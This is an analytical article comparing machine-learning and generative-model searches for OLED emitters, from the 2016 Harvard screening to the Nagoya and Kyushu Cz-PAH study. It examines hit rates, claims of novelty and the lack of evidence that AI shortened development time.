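Chemists had been using machine learning to find OLED emitters for ten years when the Nagoya and Kyushu study appeared. The earlier searches differed from it mainly in where they got their candidates and training data, and in whether a model chose each new calculation.

### Early searches at Harvard and Kyulux

Gómez-Bombarelli, Aguilera-Iparraguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Design of efficient molecular organic light-emitting diodes by a high-throughput virtual screening*, searched 1.6 million virtual molecules for TADF emitters, especially blue ones. The team, from Harvard, MIT and Samsung, built each molecule from an electron donor, an electron acceptor and up to two bridging groups. It ran TDDFT calculations on 40,000 randomly chosen molecules and trained a neural network on the results. The network then ranked the remaining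 molecules. The team ran calculations on those ranked highest and periodically retrained the network with the new results. In total, it ran calculations on more than 400,000 molecules, of which about 900 looked extremely promising.

Between two and six synthetic chemists then voted yes, no or unsure on the best candidates, in batches of about 100. According to R&D World, the team nicknamed its voting site "molecular Tinder", and Gómez-Bombarelli said the "spark of genius" still came from people.

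The paper reports OLEDs made with four of the molecules, with maximum EQEs from 11.9% to 22.0%. The predicted emission wavelengths in toluene were wrong by only 7 nanometres on average, but the devices emitted green light, at 501 to 524 nanometres. One molecule, L1, emitted at 451 nanometres in toluene and 501 in its device. Donor–acceptor molecules often change colour with their surroundings. The rigid Cz-PAHs probably change less, so a calculation on a single molecule should predict the colour of the finished device more accurately.

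Kyulux, a Japanese company that develops TADF materials based on research at Kyushu University, described a similar search in 2020. According to JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work, a computer generated at least 10,000 candidates from design rules. Kyulux ran quantum-chemical calculations on several hundred, trained a model on the results and used it to predict the others' properties. Engineers chose which molecules to make, and the measurements went back into the model.

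The company claimed that this method found promising materials ten times faster than combining researchers' knowledge with quantum chemistry. Its announcement gives no project times to support the figure. The company attributed the gain to starting experiments only after narrowing down the candidates, but the older method could also narrow them down by calculation. Running calculations on several hundred molecules instead of 10,000 would shorten that step by a factor of ten or more, so the claim may refer only to calculation time.

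The announcement also reports that the lifetime of the company's blue devices had increased at least 100-fold since the programme began. Some of the gain came from mixing two host materials to balance the charges, so the total doesn't measure what machine learning contributed.

### Learning from measured molecules

The Nagoya and Kyushu network learned from calculated properties, whereas Kim, Cheon and colleagues built models to predict the emission width and peak wavelength of boron-based multiple-resonance molecules in *Advancing efficiency in deep-blue OLEDs* (2025). Their group, which included Chihaya Adachi of Kyushu University, seems to have used the models to guide its own designs rather than to rank a complete library.

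The training data were probably measurements. A table in *Accelerating OLED development with machine learning* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a study with the same two targets, whose models were trained on about 400 measured molecules. The best model predicted emission width with an R² of 0.79 and a typical error of 4.7 nanometres. That is accurate enough to separate a 20-nanometre emitter from a 40-nanometre one, but not to rank molecules whose widths are all between 17 and 23 nanometres.

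The resulting molecule, ν-DABNA-O-xy, gave a deep-blue OLED with an emission width of 19 nanometres and a colour y coordinate of 0.07. The maximum EQE was about 27.5% with a simple emissive layer and 41.3% with a sensitiser, compared with 35.2% for the Cz-PAH-2 device. But the sensitiser added nearly 14 percentage points without any change to the emitter, so a record EQE is weak evidence of how good the search was.

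Researchers can now collect measured data automatically. For *Machine-Learning Predictions of Photoluminescence in Molecules Exhibiting Thermally Activated Delayed Fluorescence*, Huang and Cole (2026) used software to extract 643 emission wavelengths from published papers. Models trained on these wavelengths had average errors below 0.13 eV, or a little over 20 nanometres for blue light. Training took less than three minutes on a laptop.

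Measurements include effects that a calculation on an isolated molecule leaves out, but they exist only for molecules that someone has already made, and very few exist for boron-free emitters with small gaps. Calculated data were therefore the better choice for the Cz-PAH search.

### Generating new molecules

A generative model produces candidate molecules instead of ranking a list. In *Harnessing generative AI for efficient organic materials discovery in low-data regimes*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to design green TADF emitters. The work came from KAIST in South Korea, with co-authors at Samsung SDI, SK Materials JNC and other institutions.

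The team took 1,182 known OLED molecules from the literature and calculated each one's lowest singlet energy and ΔEST by TDDFT. The calculations succeeded for 1,118. A program then cut these molecules at bonds that chemists know how to form, which gave 589 different building blocks.

The model starts from one block and a pair of target properties. At each step it estimates the probability that the molecule is finished. If it continues, it scores every block, chooses one, and chooses the atom to attach it to. During training it learned to rebuild the known molecules from their blocks, given the molecules' calculated properties. It had no labels for which blocks were donors and which were acceptors, but it often combined them as a chemist would.

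The team asked for 1,000 molecules in each of three colours, all with a gap of 0.1 eV. It counted a molecule as a hit if its calculated gap was below 0.2 eV and its singlet energy was in the right range. For comparison, it randomly combined the donors, acceptors and bridges from the 2016 search.

| Target colour | Hits from the model | Hits from random combination |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 12.1% | 0.9% |
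| Green | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| Red | 26.5% | 0.1% |

The average hit rate was 18.4% for the model's designs and 0.73% for the random set, a 25-fold difference, although the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as over 100-fold. The factor is about 13 or 14 for blue and green. It exceeds 100 only for red, where the random set contained just one hit. The percentages exclude molecules that failed the validity checks or calculations, about three in ten of the model's blue designs.

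The abstract separately claims a 100-fold reduction in computation, based on the 400,000 calculations in the 2016 search. The number of candidates is a better measure of what the calculations found than the four emitters each project reported, because each team chose how many molecules to make. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues identified about 3,000 candidates with a gap below 0.175 eV and reasonably strong emission, or about one per 130 calculations. The KAIST team needed at most 4,200 calculations, including the training data, to find 185 candidates across the three colours, or about one per 23 calculations. That is roughly a sixfold reduction, although the 2016 filter was somewhat stricter.

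The KAIST study's main strength is that it reports what happened at each stage. Of the 1,000 green designs, 518 were light enough to evaporate, and 496 of those had complete calculations. Of these, 72 passed the filters for colour, gap, emission and orbital energies. The team found practical synthetic routes for 17 and made the four whose ingredients were easiest to obtain and afford.

All four emitted green light and showed delayed fluorescence. Their EQEs were around 10% at 1,000 candelas per square metre, and the best was 11.22%. These are modest results for green, although EQE at that brightness is a harder test than the maximum EQE that Nagoya and Kyushu report. The model also produced 48 blue candidates that passed the filters, but the team made none of them.

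This generator could not have designed the Cz-PAHs, because it joins finished blocks and a new framework of 13 fused rings would already have to be one of them. Listing every framework suited that problem better.

### Choosing each next calculation

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose which molecule to calculate next. Won, Aizawa and colleagues, mainly at Osaka and Hokkaido universities, applied it to 1,400 candidates in *Bayesian molecular optimization for accelerating reverse intersystem crossing* (2025). Every candidate had the same sulfur-containing acceptor, thioxanthone, but the donors attached to it varied.

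Their model, a Gaussian process, gives each uncalculated molecule a predicted value, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. If the best value found so far is b, the expected improvement from calculating that molecule is

EI = (μ − b) × P(z) + σ × h(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

where h(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and P(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the fastest RISC rate so far is 10 million per second, which is 7 on a logarithmic scale. A molecule with a prediction of 7.1 ± 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. One with a prediction of 6.8 ± 1.0 has 0.31, so the program calculates the second molecule first, even though its prediction is below the current best.

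The team tested the method on 200 molecules whose rates it had already calculated. With the best set of inputs, the program found the fastest molecule within 55 steps in all 100 trials. A random sample of 55 molecules would include the fastest one 27.5% of the time. With a less suitable set of inputs, the search took up to 148 steps, so the method depends heavily on the inputs used to describe the molecules.

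In the full search, the team added 100 calculations to the first 200 and found 78 molecules with calculated rates above 10 million per second. It made one molecule, MCz-p2. The model had predicted a rate of 111 million per second, and the measured rate was 130 million. That agreement was partly luck, because the model's typical error was a factor of about eight.

The device emitted at 495 nanometres with a maximum EQE of 25.7%, which fell only to 22.8% at 5,000 candelas per square metre. Few of the narrow blue emitters described earlier keep nearly as much of their efficiency at that brightness. But MCz-p2 has a broader spectrum and a greener colour, so it solves a different problem from the Cz-PAHs.

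The search also provides an example of how ranking molecules by ΔEST can be misleading. MCz-p2 has a calculated gap of 0.110 eV, compared with only 0.042 eV for a related molecule, Acr-p2. Yet the calculated RISC rate of MCz-p2 is 26 times higher because its spin–orbit coupling is much stronger.

Chemists may not have needed the program to find MCz-p2. The search also picked out MCz-TXT, which another group had reported in 2021 with a rate of 110 million per second. Both molecules have two carbazole units at the same positions on thioxanthone. They differ only in four side groups, which are methyl in MCz-TXT and phenyl in MCz-p2. Finding a known fast molecule is good evidence that the method works, but a chemist who had read the 2021 paper could reasonably have tried the phenyl version next.

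Bayesian optimisation is a form of active learning, which can also be used to make a model accurate across a whole library. In a December 2025 study, Tchapet Njafa and colleagues tested several versions of active learning on 747 molecules, using only calculations. With 880 training samples, choosing the most uncertain cases gave an average error of 0.054 eV in ΔEST, compared with 0.058 eV for random sampling. In a separate test, the best strategy did 5% better than random sampling, while another, upper confidence bound, did 30% worse.

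Even the small gains may not carry over to the Cz-PAH library. The study counted each of its 747 molecules under several calculation methods and surroundings, giving 2,943 samples. Part of the benefit could come from skipping near-repeats, which a library of distinct frameworks doesn't have. Upper confidence bound failed on average accuracy, the only measure the study used, but it can still be useful for finding an extreme molecule because it favours molecules with high predicted values or large uncertainties.

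### Is the pipeline new?

Nagoya University's English release describes a "single continuous discovery pipeline", from generating molecules to testing devices, as a key innovation. Its Japanese release also presents this pipeline as what is new about the study. That claim is hard to accept given the other searches.

| Search | Candidates | Training data | Method | Molecules made | Best EQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
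| Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues | 1.6 million | Over 400,000 calculations | Neural network, retrained during the search | At least 4 | 22.0%, green |
| Kyulux | Over 10,000 | Several hundred calculations, plus experiments | Prediction with feedback | – | – |
| Kim, Cheon and colleagues | – | Probably about 400 measurements | Models of width and colour | At least 1 | 41.3%, deep blue, with sensitiser |
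| Won and colleagues | 1,400 | 300 calculations | Bayesian optimisation | 1 | 25.7%, greenish blue |
| Tchapet Njafa and colleagues | 747 | Fast calculations | Active learning | 0 | – |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | 1,000 green designs | 1,118 calculations | Generative model | 4 | 11.2% at 1,000 cd/m², green |
| Nagoya and Kyushu | 19,518 | 944 calculations | Graph neural network | 2 | 35.2%, blue |

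The "integrated" process in the 2016 paper included every stage of the Nagoya and Kyushu pipeline: generating molecules, quantum chemistry, machine learning, synthesis, optical measurements and device tests. The KAIST study also went from computer-generated molecules to working OLEDs. Kyulux's method is even closer to the Nagoya and Kyushu search, because Kyulux also calculated the properties of a few per cent of a library of ten thousand or more molecules and predicted the rest.

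In the older searches, the Harvard team retrained its network as calculations came in, and Kyulux fed laboratory measurements back into its model. The Nagoya and Kyushu releases describe a single pass with no such feedback.

The pipeline was an advance on Nagoya's 2024 search for near-infrared emitters, in which the team calculated every candidate. The newer parts of the work are chemical. None of the other searches in the table combined a systematic list of boron-free fused frameworks with training data from SCS-CC2, which suits multiple-resonance molecules much better than TDDFT does. None reports a boron-free emitter with both a narrow blue spectrum and an EQE above 30%. A claim to novelty based on that combination would be much stronger than one based on connecting the stages.

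### What would show that AI saved time?

The Japanese release says the study demonstrated the overwhelming usefulness of a data-driven approach that dramatically cuts development time and cost, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't compare the approach with any other.

Other researchers make similar claims. Marc Baldo, a co-author of the 2016 paper, told R&D World that screening had significantly reduced the need for synthesis and testing. In November 2026 Ching Tang, who built the 1987 Kodak OLED with VanSlyke, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that AI can design OLED molecules faster and more accurately than people working alone. Sina's *OLED之父称中国OLED5年追韩邓青云看好中国AI设计OLED分子* (2026) includes his remarks. Both men's expertise gives their opinions some weight, but neither report includes measurements.

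None of these studies compared a model's choices with those of chemists working unaided, which would be a direct test. The KAIST and Osaka teams compared their methods with random selection, which is much easier to beat because a chemist would not choose donors and acceptors at random. The KAIST baseline was especially weak for red, since its fragments came from a search that focused on blue.

A full trial would be expensive because each side would need about 39 molecules for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming half of the model's molecules worked and a fifth of the chemists' did. But the Nagoya and Kyushu team could run a version on the computer for much less. Chemists could pick 50 molecules from the library without seeing the predictions, and the team could calculate their gaps by SCS-CC2 and compare them with the gaps of the network's 50. This would take about a twentieth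 as much computing as the original sample.

It would also help to know how many molecules failed. Both Cz-PAHs worked, but two successes out of two would happen about one time in 20 even if only 22% of the network's recommendations were good. KAIST's four out of four is better evidence, because the success rate would have to be 47% for that result to be equally likely. These calculations assume that the teams reported every molecule they tried to make. The 2016 paper checks its colour predictions against 17 measurements on compounds from the search but gives device results for only four compounds, so its overall success rate is unclear. The Nagoya and Kyushu releases do not say whether any syntheses failed.

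None of these studies reports the total time from the start of a project to a working device, which would be the most relevant measure of speed. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues come closest for the time people spent, estimating that each person took about four hours to vote on a batch. For the 14 batches labelled A to N, that adds up to between 110 and 340 hours of chemists' time. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that their model produces a molecule in under a second, whereas a calculation takes tens to hundreds of minutes.

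Faster calculations may shorten a project only slightly. If a team spends three months on calculations and 21 months making molecules and devices, eliminating the calculations entirely would shorten the project by only an eighth. The larger saving would come from making fewer bad molecules, but measuring it requires the missing comparison with chemists. Studies in the field do not usually record this kind of information. The table by Qiao and colleagues summarises 23 machine-learning studies of OLED materials by algorithm, accuracy and amount of data, but does not list how many molecules each team made.

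### Active learning and automated synthesis

The Nagoya and Kyushu team plans to extend its search to a wider range of nitrogen-containing fused molecules, use active learning to choose new calculations, and connect the search to automated synthesis. According to the Japanese release, these steps may make finding good candidates more efficient.

Active learning would probably do little more than save some calculations if the same search were repeated. It would help more in the wider search, where a random sample of the same size would cover a smaller share of the frameworks.

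The Osaka and Hokkaido test is more relevant to the team's choice of strategy than the average errors in the December 2025 study, because the team needs exceptional molecules and the test measured how quickly a program found the best one. Active learning could also make it practical to search by RISC rate, which would be a better guide than the gap to efficiency at working brightness. Calculating a rate takes more computation than calculating a gap, so each calculation avoided would save more computation.

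Automated synthesis addresses a bigger bottleneck, because all three searches produced far more candidates than the chemists could make. The 2016 team found about 900 extremely promising molecules and reported devices for four. Won and colleagues had 129 molecules with predicted rates above 100 million per second and made one. The Nagoya and Kyushu researchers made two of their 50 candidates.

None of these teams describes using automation, and there is little evidence yet that it would help with Cz-PAHs in particular. Automated synthesis still requires a workable route, and at KAIST only 17 of the 72 filtered designs had one, although the model had assembled them from blocks to make synthesis easier. Fused frameworks are likely to be harder, because closing rings inside a crowded framework may require different conditions for each molecule, while joining blocks can use much the same reaction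 each time.

If the team could automate even part of this work, the measurements might be as valuable as the time saved. Measured gaps for twenty Cz-PAHs would be enough to show whether SCS-CC2 makes consistent errors for this family. If it does, the network could learn to correct them.
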